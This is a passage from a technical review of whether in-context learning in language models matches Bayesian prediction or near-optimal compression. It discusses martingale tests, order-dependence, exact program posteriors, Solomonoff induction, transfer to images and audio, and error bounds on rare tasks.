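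The upper threshold seems to reflect capacity. In a reduced model of the task recognition head, the limit rose roughly exponentially with the size of the averaged vector, up to about 100 dimensions. Removing one hidden layer from the part that reads the vector cut the limit tenfold. This supports a modified form of Elmoznino and colleagues' conjecture, in which the network learns the broader solution first, rather than after failing to memorise the list, and limited capacity prevents memorisation from replacing it.

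However, the circuits do not correspond one to one with the priors. The reduced model generalised to new chains without an induction head when the pool was sufficiently diverse and the vector had about 100 dimensions, enough for all the transition probabilities of a ten-state chain. A full transformer that Gibson and colleagues prevented from forming induction heads could also generalise to new chains. Finding a task recognition head in a network therefore doesn't show that the network can handle only the tasks in its training pool.

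## Whether language models update as either ideal requires

Experimenters could compute the ideal predictions for small transformers because they had chosen the training tasks. Nobody can do this for a large language model, since its task distribution is unknown. Some researchers instead test for a property that all Bayesian predictors in a class must have, whatever their priors. Others choose a prior themselves and measure how far language models' predictions are from its exact posterior. Language models have done badly on both kinds of test, although the results rule out less than some of the papers conclude.

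### Imagined data and the martingale property

Suppose a coin has landed heads three times in four tosses. A Bayesian with a uniform prior on the bias gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the fifth toss. Now suppose the Bayesian imagines the fifth toss by drawing it at random from this prediction. With probability 2/3 the imagined toss is heads, and the predicted probability of heads on the sixth toss rises to 5/7. With probability 1/3 it is tails, and the prediction falls to 4/7. The average is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3, which equals the original prediction. An imagined toss contains no information about the coin, so on average it shouldn't change the prediction.

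Statisticians call this the martingale property. After n observed items, for every value z and every k,

P(item n+1 is z | first n items) = P(item n+k is z | first n items).

To estimate the right side, the predictor generates the items in between many times and averages the predictions that follow. The equality holds for any exchangeable predictor, because swapping items n+1 and n+k leaves the probability of the sequence unchanged. A Bayesian mixture of tasks with independent items is exchangeable whatever its prior weights, so a predictor that violates the equality cannot be such a mixture.

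A predictor that exaggerates the majority violates the martingale property, which requires that its average prediction stay the same when it simulates new data from its own forecasts. Suppose it gives heads a probability of h²/(h² + t²), where h and t are the numbers of heads and tails so far. After three heads and one tail, this probability is 0.9. If the predictor then simulates one more toss, its average prediction rises to 0.916, so it becomes more confident without any new data. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) calls such a shift an introspective hallucination. In the paper's example, a drug company has results for half of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to simulate the rest. If the model violates the martingale property, its forecast for a given patient can depend on how many simulated patients come first.

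A predictor can pass the test without being exchangeable. One example is the gradient-descent coder described earlier, which moves a quarter of the way towards each result. If it gives heads a probability of 0.6, an imagined toss moves that to 0.7 after heads or 0.45 after tails, and the weighted average is still 0.6. But its total code length depends on the order of the tosses, so no prior over coins reproduces its predictions.

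Failing the test does not rule out a Bayesian mixture over tasks with ordered items, such as the hidden Markov models of Xie and colleagues. The probabilities for items n+1 and n+k have to match only if the order of the items carries no information, and in most text the order is informative.

### Testing the property on language models

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 and Mistral with 7 billion weights each, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. These models are now several generations old. The data were of three types:

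- **Coin tosses**, with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.
- **Normally distributed numbers**, with a variance of 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1.
- **Short patient records in words.** Half of the patients had a symptom, and the probability of disease was 0.7 with the symptom and 0.3 without it.

In the prompts, Falck and colleagues described the type of distribution and said that the observations were independent draws from it. For the coins and the numbers, each prompt contained 20, 50 or 100 observations, and each model generated 200 continuations, either half or twice as long as the observed data. One statistic compared the average of the first half of the continuations with that of the second half. Another checked whether the relation between generated items depended on how far apart they were. The researchers calculated the range in which each statistic would fall 95% of the time for an exact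 Bayesian predictor.

Most models stayed within the range on short continuations of coin tosses, with GPT-4 as the main exception, but more fell outside it on long continuations. Every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on normally distributed data with a mean of −1 and 100 observations. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the patient records. The larger GPT-3 did better on coins than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that the cause of this ordering may be instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

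A failure means that the drift was larger than sampling noise, but the drift can still be small. For a roughly fair coin and 200 continuations of 100 tosses, the range for the first statistic extends only about 1.4 percentage points either side of zero, compared with nearly 3 points for continuations of 25 tosses. The long test is therefore about twice as sensitive, which may account for some of the extra failures. Another likely cause is that errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from Bayesian prediction at each step, the chance of at least one departure is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100.

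Even a small drift can matter for estimates of uncertainty. The posterior variance of a fair coin's bias after 100 tosses is only about 0.0025, so an error of that size in the second statistic would make any estimate of the variance useless. A separate test on fair coins measured how fast the models' uncertainty shrank with more observations. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident with few observations. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

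The choice of comparison prior hardly affects these results. With 50 tosses, changing from a uniform prior to one that strongly favours tails moved the limits of the range by only about 0.0001. Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian. The evidence supports this conclusion if "Bayesian" means predicting exactly as a mixture of independent draws would. It doesn't show how close the models come to such a mixture, or whether they fit one in which order matters. It might be reasonable for a model trained on ordinary text to assign some probability to the numbers in a list not being independent draws, even when the prompt describes them that way.

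### Whether averaging over orders restores Bayesian prediction

Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, reply that order-dependence is compatible with nearly optimal compression. They attribute order-dependence to position encodings, which mark where each token is in a transformer's prompt and make the prediction depend on the order of the examples even when that order is irrelevant. But position encodings aren't the only cause. Order also matters because each position in a language model can use information only from earlier ones.

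The first version of the paper claims that transformers minimise the expected complexity of a sequence X given its ordering π, and that

average of K(X|π) = K(X) + I(X; π),

where I(X; π) is the information that the sequence and the ordering share. The sign is wrong. A program can ignore extra input, so K(X|π) is at most K(X) plus a constant, and shared information should reduce it. Nor does training minimise Kolmogorov complexity. It minimises log loss.

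The experiment in that version has a similar problem. Chlon and colleagues gave GPT-3 sequences with equal numbers of zeros and ones, and measured how much the log probability of a symbol changed when the model also saw the symbol just before it. They treat this change as a violation of the martingale property, but the extra symbol is data, and any Bayesian who is learning will update on it. After five heads and five tails, the coin predictor with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 1/2, and after one more head it gives 7/13. By this measure, the predictor's violation at the twelfth symbol is about 0.08, compared with about 0.03 on the curve that Chlon and colleagues fitted to GPT-3.

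They also report that the gap shrinks in proportion to log n/n, as their theory predicts, with an adjusted R² of 0.76. The theory gives only an upper limit for the constant multiplying log n/n. With the paper's own typical values, that limit is at least 19,000, while the fitted constant is 0.18, so the constant does not meaningfully test the theory. Their compression guarantee is also much weaker than the Bayesian one. It allows an excess of order √(n log n) bits. For 1,000 tosses, that is about 100 bits if the unstated constant is 1, compared with about 5 bits for the coin predictor.

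A later revision of the paper has a sounder argument. Let b be the exact Bayesian prediction, q_g the network's prediction when the examples come in order g, and q̄ the average of the network's predictions over all orders. Then

average of D(b‖q_g) = D(b‖q̄) + J.

J is the average number of bits lost because the prediction varies with the order, and it is never negative. This identity holds for any predictor. Suppose the Bayesian probability is 1/2 and the network gives 0.4 for half the orders and 0.6 for the rest. The average prediction equals the Bayesian probability, and J is 0.03 bits. If the network gives 0.2 and 0.8 instead, J is 0.32 bits. Moderate order-dependence therefore adds few bits, so a network can be clearly non-exchangeable while its code is close to the shortest possible.

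The revision measures this loss in newer models. When the models answered questions from several passages of evidence, averaging the predictions over different orders of the passages reduced the loss by 0.15 bits per token for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights and by 0.014 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. On multiple-choice arithmetic questions, averaging over eight orders of the examples reduced the log loss by 0.07 bits but left accuracy at about 43%.

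The first term on the right, D(b‖q̄), can also be large, because averaging removes only the part of the error that depends on order. In a regression test, Qwen2.5 saw a list of digit pairs from a noisy linear rule and had to predict the next output. Its divergence from the exact Bayesian prediction fell from 0.39 bits after 25 examples to 0.13 after 100. With two inputs instead of one, it fell from 0.67 to 0.32. A version with twice as many weights was no closer to the Bayesian prediction after 100 examples.

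The claim that language models are "Bayesian in expectation" also doesn't explain the results of the martingale tests. Falck and colleagues shuffled the observed data for each continuation, so their statistics already averaged over many orders, and the models' predictions still drifted.

If a model's predictions depend on the order of data known to be exchangeable, the Bayesian account's mixture of independent tasks is at best an approximation of the model, with an error that can be measured in bits. The description-length account doesn't require exchangeability, but when the data are exchangeable, every bit of J makes the code longer, so a better compressor would depend less on the order. Under both accounts, order-dependence on such data is therefore a shortfall from the ideal, and neither account predicts its size.

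### An exact posterior over short programs

A predictor can satisfy the martingale property whether or not it favors simple rules. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, tested for this preference with a small programming language for which they could compute an exact posterior. Its five instructions move left or right along a tape of bits, flip a bit, and open or close a loop. They ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions on a set of inputs, with limits on running time and memory, and recorded the outputs.

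Each program has a prior weight of 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits. A program of three instructions takes 11 bits and one of six takes 19, so the shorter program has 256 times the weight. Given some examples, the posterior predictive probability of an answer is the total weight of the programs that fit the examples and produce that answer, divided by the total weight of all programs that fit the examples. The tape starts full of zeros, which makes outputs with many zeros easy to produce. Ozelim and Zenil corrected for this by treating zeros and ones symmetrically.

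In the induction tasks, a language model saw up to eight examples of a hidden program's inputs and outputs and had to give the output for a new input. In the continuation tasks, it saw a program's output one bit at a time and had to predict whether a 0, a 1 or the end came next. The test covered 105 configurations, each a combination of a model, a numerical precision and a way of running the model. Answer probabilities were available for 81 of these configurations, which covered 46 distinct models.

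The best models answered 92% of the induction questions correctly after eight examples, while the exact posterior's top answer was always right after five. But 45 of the 46 models gave probabilities farther from the exact posterior than those of a baseline that treats 0, 1 and the end as equally likely at every step. The exception, gpt-oss-20b, was about as close as the baseline. Accuracy and closeness to the posterior were not significantly correlated. Larger models were more accurate but not detectably closer. The induction scores used only programs of up to six instructions, but rescoring with all 86 million programs changed little.

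A language model's distance from the exact posterior does not show that it predicts badly, because Ozelim and Zenil did not draw their tasks from the prior. They selected tasks to cover a range of output lengths and complexities, which over-represents outputs that are unlikely under the prior. On the continuation tasks, the exact posterior had a loss of 2.65 bits per symbol, compared with 1.59 for the baseline, and 39 of the 80 configurations scored on both kinds of task predicted the outputs better than the posterior did.

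Most of the divergence from the posterior comes from predicting when an output ends, which accounts for 89% of it on continuation tasks. After two bits, the posterior gave the end an average probability of 0.82, although every selected output had at least three bits. When Ozelim and Zenil compared only the probabilities of 0 and 1, 69 of 80 configurations were still farther from the posterior than the baseline was, but the ranking of the models was largely different.

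The prompts also didn't specify the prior that the language models were supposed to use. They mentioned a fixed program but not the programming language, the weights, the length limit or how Ozelim and Zenil selected the tasks. A model whose prior favors programs like those on the web could reasonably predict differently. The longest program in the set takes only 37 bits, so switching programming languages could easily change every complexity by as much as the whole range. Distance from this posterior is therefore not evidence of irrationality. Ozelim and Zenil say so and propose a follow-up in which the prompt describes the language and the prior.

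### Tests that allow for other priors

Part of the benchmark depends less on the choice of prior. If the true program is deterministic and has prior weight w, its posterior weight after some examples is w divided by the combined weight of all programs that still fit. New examples can only remove programs from that total, so the true program's posterior weight never falls. A Bayesian can still temporarily drop a correct answer if an example eliminates wrong programs that also predicted it and leaves another answer with more weight. The exact posterior's top answer changed from wrong to right 406 times and from right to wrong 46 times, and it always returned to the right answer later.

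The language models' answers changed from right to wrong 6,545 times and from wrong to right 13,702 times. Nearly a quarter of the tasks that a configuration had solved at some point ended with a wrong answer after eight examples. This is good evidence of unstable updating, though some of the changes may be noise. One commercial model, Claude Fable 5, gave the same answer only 86% of the time to identical prompts sent a few hours apart.

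Ozelim and Zenil also apply the regret bound to other priors. If a mixture of deterministic programs loses more than 10 bits on an output, it must have given the true program a weight below 1/1,024. The total loss was above 10 bits in 86.7% of 23,998 configuration-output pairs and above 20 bits in 39.3%.

The 10-bit threshold is easy to exceed. The equal-probability baseline loses log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, per symbol, so it exceeds 10 bits on any output of six or more bits. But it never exceeds 14.3 bits, because the longest output has eight bits and an end marker. Losses above 20 bits therefore show that the models often gave high probability to wrong symbols. Much of this error again involves the end marker. Before the first bit, when no output can end, the median model gave the end marker a probability of 0.44. For the bits alone, 26.1% of losses exceeded 10 bits and 8.4% exceeded 20 bits.

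No finite loss can rule out every prior, because a prior can give the true program an arbitrarily small weight. A stronger test is whether the loss per symbol falls towards zero, as it eventually must for any mixture that includes the true program. Over the fifth to eighth predictions after the start, the models lost 2.3 bits per symbol in total but only 0.6 on the bits alone, and the loss on the bits was falling. Nine predictions are too few to tell whether that loss would reach zero.

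### The dispute over Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction extends this kind of prior to all computable generators. Young and Witbrock (2024) proposed modelling transformers as resource-limited approximations to Solomonoff induction. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim that language models approximate it. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) reject this interpretation in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*.

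Because a trained network is computable, the regret bound guarantees that Solomonoff induction would lose at most K bits more than the network, where K is the network's Kolmogorov complexity. To call the network an approximation of Solomonoff induction, we need evidence that the network does nearly as well as Solomonoff induction. The bound doesn't provide this, since it holds equally for a network with random weights. By Putnam's argument, no computable predictor can do nearly as well on every computable source, so anyone who claims that a network approximates Solomonoff induction needs to specify which sources the claim covers and how large the error may be. According to Zenil and colleagues, a later version of Wan and Mei's paper describes a computable substitute for the Solomonoff prior and explicitly assumes that the two are close, which is much of what critics dispute.

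Zenil and colleagues object that next-token training fits the conditional probabilities in the training data and that its objective gives no extra weight to short programs. They are right about the objective, since its best predictor would be Solomonoff's only if the training sequences came from a universal mixture. But a network trained on varied text could still come to favour patterns with short programs, as GPT-3 did in the number-sequence experiment of Goldblum and colleagues.

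Zenil and colleagues tested 26 versions of open language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion weights, on predicting digits produced by programs from a set of 177,591. They compared each model with a rule that predicts each symbol in proportion to its count so far plus ½. A Bayesian mixture that gives this rule a weight of 0.1 can never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind it. After 24 symbols, the best language model was 4.5 bits behind, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 symbols, the gap for the three best models settled at 7 to 13 bits, while others kept falling further behind.

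The 3.32-bit limit comes from giving the counting rule a weight of 0.1, but under a universal prior that weight would depend on the rule's Kolmogorov complexity. Gaps of 7 to 13 bits correspond to weights between 1/128 and 1/8,192, which are not especially small for a rule that takes a few lines of code. The three best models are therefore consistent with a universal mixture on this test. A gap that keeps growing is better evidence against a universal mixture, although 256 symbols cannot show that it would grow forever. Some of the loss also comes from probability that the models gave to tokens other than the allowed digits, which fits ordinary text, where strings of digits usually end. Zenil and Ozelim also wrote the benchmark described above, so the two sets of results are not independent.

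An informal experiment with GPT-2 gave a more favourable result. The models, trained only on text, had to predict the binary outputs of 10,000 randomly sampled programs. Their loss was clearly lower than that of statistical models that predict each bit from a fixed number of preceding bits, and fairly close to that of a transformer trained briefly on such outputs. Larger versions of GPT-2 were not consistently better. The test ignored any probability the models gave to tokens other than 0 and 1, which removes one of the largest sources of loss in the other two studies. It also measured only how well the models predicted, so it can't show whether they did well by weighting programs by their length or because text contains many of the repetitions and simple patterns that short programs produce.

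## Learning tasks unlike those in training

In the GPT-2 experiment, models trained only on text predicted the outputs of random programs fairly well, which is an example of transfer. Users often need similar transfer when a language model has to learn a task from a prompt and little in its training data resembles that task. Both accounts can explain such successes afterwards, but neither guarantees them.

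### GPT-4o and Mastermind

Elmoznino and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on their Mastermind problem, in which a secret sequence of eight digits determines the two labels of each guess. The prompt explained the rules, worked through one example, listed some guesses with their labels and asked for the labels of a new guess. GPT-4o's code for the labels was much longer than that of a small transformer trained on Mastermind, and also longer than that of a baseline that ignores the guesses and predicts each label in proportion to how often it has appeared so far.

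A longer code doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers. Suppose a label has nine possible values, and a model predicts it correctly 40% of the time but is always 99% confident. If the model spreads the other 1% evenly, its code averages about 5.8 bits per label, compared with 3.2 bits when all nine values are treated as equally likely. Overconfidence could therefore explain some of GPT-4o's result.

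The prompt also told GPT-4o to reply with only two digits, so it could not write out any reasoning. Because the rules define the whole set of possible codes, an ideal predictor would have had all the information it needed, but GPT-4o may have lacked the computation to use it. A model that can run code could list all 1.7 million codes and discard those that conflict with the examples. On a related problem, the best newer models correctly answered most of Ozelim and Zenil's questions about hidden programs. The Mastermind test is therefore a poor guide to what language models can do now, but it shows that training on an enormous range of text did not ensure a short code for a new kind of task.

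### Why neither account guarantees transfer

Elmoznino and colleagues acknowledge that a short average code on the meta-dataset does not guarantee a short code for a new dataset. Similarly, the Bayesian account gives no guarantee for a task with zero prior probability, because its regret bound is then infinite.

Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, treat compression and Bayesian prediction as one framework. They argue that a network trained on varied sequences learns to compress a new one by inferring what process generated it, and that this amounts to Bayesian inference over the processes behind the training data. They note that the framework offers no guarantees outside the training distribution, where a network's predictions may differ arbitrarily from those of the exact predictor it matched during training.

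*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) trained networks on binary sequences from Markov models in which each symbol depends on a varying number of previous symbols. An exact Bayesian predictor exists for this problem. On sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training, the largest LSTM and the largest transformer both matched it. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the exact predictor still worked and the LSTMs got only moderately worse, but the transformers failed badly, probably because their position encodings had no training beyond position 256. The two networks had the same training prior and nearly the same code length on training data, so no one could have predicted from either quantity which one would fail.

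Even an exact Bayesian predictor can learn only some things from a prompt. If a coin predictor has a uniform prior on the bias, a prompt with 70 heads and 30 tails makes it predict heads with a probability of about 0.7. But no sequence of tosses will make it expect a coin whose bias is either 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, because its posterior never has two peaks. More generally, Genewein and colleagues report that some prompt can concentrate the posterior on a single task with positive prior weight, but that usually no prompt can make the posterior match a mixture of several tasks, even if each has positive weight.

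### Training on the outputs of random programs

One way to avoid zero weights is to train on every computable task, which Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to approximate. The Solomonoff prior is impossible to compute exactly, but running random programs on a universal machine produces samples from it. A network that fitted unlimited samples perfectly would carry out Solomonoff induction.

Programs can run forever, so the researchers stopped each one after 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols. Their programming language has seven instructions, which move along a tape, raise or lower the number in a cell, jump to another part of the program, or append the current number to the output. Each program had 200 memory cells. Most random programs print something trivial, so the researchers used a sampling method that made interesting programs 137 times as common. They proved that the prior stays universal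 under such changes if mild conditions hold, including that every finite program has a positive probability. The resulting distribution is the ordinary Solomonoff prior of some other universal machine.

They trained transformers, LSTMs and three other kinds of recurrent network, two of which had an external memory. Each kind came in three sizes and trained on 64 million sequences. On new program outputs, larger networks generally did better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. Every network's loss was below an upper bound on the loss of Solomonoff induction. The bound is loose because it uses a shortened version of the program that produced the sequence and ignores other programs that print the same sequence, so beating it does not show that the networks predict as well as Solomonoff induction would.

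The researchers then tested the networks on other kinds of data. On 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, the transformers were slightly more accurate than a baseline that guesses uniformly at random. This is a weak baseline, since a network that had only learned to repeat common symbols might also beat it. On the variable-order Markov sequences, LSTMs showed the most transfer. These results are evidence of some transfer, but they are far from showing universal prediction. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the networks are universal in the way Solomonoff induction is.

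A more recent experiment gives better evidence that abstract data can help with language. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) generated sequences from a grid of cells. At each step, a small neural network with random weights set each cell's next state based on its neighbours' states. Each sequence had its own random network, so a transformer could predict the sequence well only by inferring the update rule from it.

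After 164 million tokens of this data, the transformers trained on ordinary text, mathematics or code. In the main comparisons, their final perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average log loss in bits, was 4–6% lower than without the first stage. A 6% reduction is about 0.09 bits per token. Starting with 1.6 billion tokens of natural language instead gave a smaller benefit. Simpler cellular automata worked best for code and more complex ones for mathematics and web text, so simplicity alone did not determine which data were useful. Because the weights kept changing during the second stage, the experiment shows that the first stage helped the networks learn language during training, which is different from learning a new kind of task from a prompt with fixed weights.

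### From text to images and audio

Compressing images and audio with a language model is a direct test of its fixed weights. Delétang and colleagues used models trained on text to predict images and speech recordings byte by byte. The compressed sizes below are from Genewein and colleagues. They are percentages of the original size and exclude the models' weights. Chinchilla is a family of language models from Google DeepMind, and PNG and FLAC are standard formats for images and audio.

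| Compressor | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion weights | 11.3% | 62.2% | 24.9% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |
| PNG | 80.6% | 61.7% | 37.6% |
| FLAC | 88.9% | 60.9% | 30.3% |

The small transformer compresses text far better than PNG or FLAC, but it more than doubles the size of the images and audio. It gives high probability to bytes that are common in text, so it needs many bits to encode other bytes. A good code for one kind of data can therefore be a terrible code for another. Something about the larger models prevents this, since the largest Chinchilla model compresses images better than PNG and audio better than FLAC.

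Larger models may transfer better because of their size or their training data. The networks that transferred weakly in the experiments of Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues had at most 20 million weights. Transfer seems to appear somewhere between that size and a billion weights, but the larger models also trained on more data from more varied sources. Genewein and colleagues describe two possible explanations for generalisation to apparently new tasks. The training data may be so broad that these tasks are effectively inside the training distribution, or the tasks may really be outside it and the architecture's biases may let the model generalise to them. They consider the question open.

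### What a small average error allows

If the training prior is universal, every computable task has some weight, so a new kind of task is just a rare one. Li and Teng showed that a network whose expected log loss is only η bits per sequence above the minimum can still need about η/w extra bits on a task of weight w. They proved similar results for the error in the predicted probabilities.

At each position, they square the difference between the predicted and true probabilities of each possible symbol and add up the squares. If the next bit is certain to be 1 and a network gives each bit a probability of 1/2, the error at that position is (1 − ½)² + (0 − ½)² = ½. They then average this error over the ways the sequence could have begun and sum over all positions.

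Averaged over tasks according to the prior, the errors satisfy an exact identity:

average error of the network = average error of the mixture + distance from network to mixture.

The distance is the same sum of squares, but between the network's predictions and the mixture's. The identity holds because the mixture's prediction is the posterior average of the tasks' predictions. The mean squared distance from a set of points to any fixed point equals the variance of the points plus the squared distance from their mean to the fixed point. The last term is at most η ln 2. For η = 0.01, the network's average error over the whole sequence is therefore less than 0.007 above that of the ideal predictor.

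For any single task, the bound is much weaker:

error ≤ 1.1 × (log₂ 1/w + η/w), with the constant rounded.

If w = 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million) and η = 0.01, the first term is 20 and the second is about 10,500. These are close to the figures for log loss.

Li and Teng's predictor, which assigns equal probability to every next symbol after an unlikely opening, reaches the second term up to a constant factor. Suppose the rare task always produces the same binary sequence, and the mixture gives some opening of that sequence a probability of 2⁻²⁰. This equals the task's weight, so no other task can produce the opening, and the ideal predictor predicts each later bit with certainty.

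The predictor can be changed so that it gives each bit a probability of 1/2 for the N symbols after this opening. Each changed prediction adds at most 1 bit of log loss, and only if the opening occurs, which has a probability of 2⁻²⁰. The total expected increase is at most N × 2⁻²⁰ bits, so an allowed increase of 0.01 bits permits 10,485 changed predictions. On the rare task, the opening always occurs and each changed prediction adds an error of 1/2, for a total of about 5,240. Averaged over all tasks, this adds about 0.005, which is within the limit of 0.007.

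Under a universal prior, infinitely many tasks have a penalty of this order, however small η is. But the construction shows only that a low loss permits such a predictor. Training does not search for one, and the errors of real networks may well be spread more evenly. The penalty also needs a long sequence to build up. The error at one position can't exceed 2, so the total over 256 symbols can't exceed 512, even if the bound allows more.

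The result also applies to the description-length account, because η is also the excess in expected code length. Li and Teng examine other training objectives that would limit the error on rare tasks. One minimises the average squared code length, which penalises very long codes more heavily. If η instead measures the excess in this loss, the approximation term grows only with the square root of η/w, but the bound gains a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. A network trained this way would no longer minimise its expected code length.

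### When use differs from training

Users rarely need just one task, and they rarely draw tasks with the training frequencies. For squared error, the bound that Li and Teng give when no task is more than C times as common in use as in training has a precise form. The network's average error exceeds that of the ideal predictor for the new distribution by at most

ln 2 × (√log₂ C + √(Cη))².

Setting C = 1 gives the average-case bound of η ln 2, and setting C = 1/w covers the single rare task. Values in between are more useful because they apply to whole families of tasks.

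For example, suppose Mastermind problems make up one in a thousand training sequences, with all 1.7 million codes equally common. Each code then has a weight of about one in 1.7 billion, so with η = 0.01 the term η/w is about 17 million, and the bound for a single code is too large to be useful. But if a user draws a code at random, no task is more than 1,000 times as common as in training, so C = 1,000 and the average excess error is at most about 28. This bound on the average depends on the total weight of the family, however many codes it contains.

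Raising the family's share of training to 10% reduces C to 10 and the bound to about 3, provided the network gets equally close to the new mixture. The original tasks keep the other 90%, so the same formula limits their average excess to about 0.17. Li and Teng use this calculation to explain why it helps to mix old data into fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a network to particular tasks.

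The same formula shows how much the choice of programming language can matter for training on random programs. If program lengths in two languages differ by at most c bits, C can be as large as 4^c. A difference of 10 bits allows a C of about a million, and real languages can differ by far more. Universality therefore gives little practical assurance that a network trained on programs in one language will handle tasks that are simple in another. If a family has no weight in training, no finite C exists and the theorem gives no guarantee. The theory also does not predict how networks perform on sequences longer than those in training, where Grau-Moya and colleagues' transformers failed.

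### Recombining parts and inferring a prior

When transfer does occur, Elmoznino and colleagues would attribute it to the learner, which might be biased toward combining familiar parts. Their results on hidden Markov models may be an example. They built each model from a stock of cycles through the hidden states and blocks of rules for emitting symbols. The cycles could run in either direction and at different speeds. The networks then predicted sequences from new combinations of these parts well.

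A broad prior would also explain this. A Bayesian predictor that treats the choice of each part as independent gives positive weight to combinations that never appeared in training. Earlier results on task diversity make such a prior plausible, since networks trained on many tasks often behave as if their prior were broader than the list of training tasks. Elmoznino and colleagues did not compare their networks with an exact predictor under either a narrow or a broad prior, so the experiment doesn't favour either explanation.

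*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch and colleagues, 2022) was an earlier attempt to obtain a general learner. Genewein and colleagues cite it as a demonstration that one transformer can adapt to many families of tasks through its context alone. Its experiments used modified versions of the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. Elmoznino and colleagues credit the paper with identifying conditions under which this general ability appears. Here, too, both wide training and a suitable architecture could have contributed.

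Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, test a hierarchical prior, which is a prior over priors. Their network infers a prior from related datasets in the prompt, whereas a standard prior-data fitted network has one prior fixed in its weights. Each prompt begins with 20 complete datasets of 50 examples each, followed by the examples of the target task. In the main linear regression experiment, every dataset has its own eight regression weights, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean μ that all the datasets in a prompt share. During training, μ was drawn uniformly from −8 to 8.

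The 20 earlier datasets contain plenty of information about μ. Together they have 160 vector components, and if the examples determined every component exactly, their average would typically be within about 0.08 of μ. An exact hierarchical predictor uses this estimate as the prior mean for the target task, which helps most when the target has few examples. For values of μ in the training range, the transformer closely matched the hierarchical predictor at every prompt length, and both came very close to an ideal predictor that was given μ.

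When μ was outside the training range and there were few target examples, the transformer did better than the hierarchical predictor. The hierarchical predictor gave no weight to values of μ above 8 or below −8, so no evidence could lead it to infer such values. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the transformer extrapolated to new priors. It therefore did better by departing from exact Bayesian prediction under its training prior. However, every task was a linear regression with the same noise, so a network that can adjust to a new value of μ may be unable to learn a different kind of task, such as Mastermind.

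### What each explanation would have to predict

A broad prior is testable in this setting if someone writes it down before the experiment. Suppose μ is 12, the eight inputs add up to 1, and the network has not yet seen any target examples. A predictor with the training prior would answer about 8, because its prior excludes larger means, while one with a flat prior over all values of μ would answer about 12. Zhu and colleagues' results already count against the training prior. Someone who proposes the flat prior would also have to predict how the network's answers change as target examples arrive and how they vary with μ. If the answers levelled off at 10, both priors would be wrong, and a third prior invented to fit that result would be open to the charge of being a just-so story.

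Explanations based on the learner need a similar commitment. The transformers' failure on long sequences is a good model. They had never trained on positions beyond 256, which was a reason to expect trouble there that did not apply to the LSTMs. This supports Elmoznino and colleagues' preference for explanations in terms of features that researchers control. However, the prediction is based on the position encodings and does not use code length or the simplicity of models. A bias toward combining parts could support a comparable prediction if a researcher first measured how many examples each architecture needs to learn new combinations in one family of tasks, then used those measurements to predict code lengths in another family.

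The two explanations make different predictions about how well language models compress images and audio. If a broad prior is responsible, the same architecture should transfer better after training on more varied text, even with the same number of tokens. If the architecture's biases are responsible, different architectures should transfer differently after training on the same text, even when they compress that text equally well. Existing comparisons between small and large models vary both network size and training data, so they can't distinguish between the explanations.
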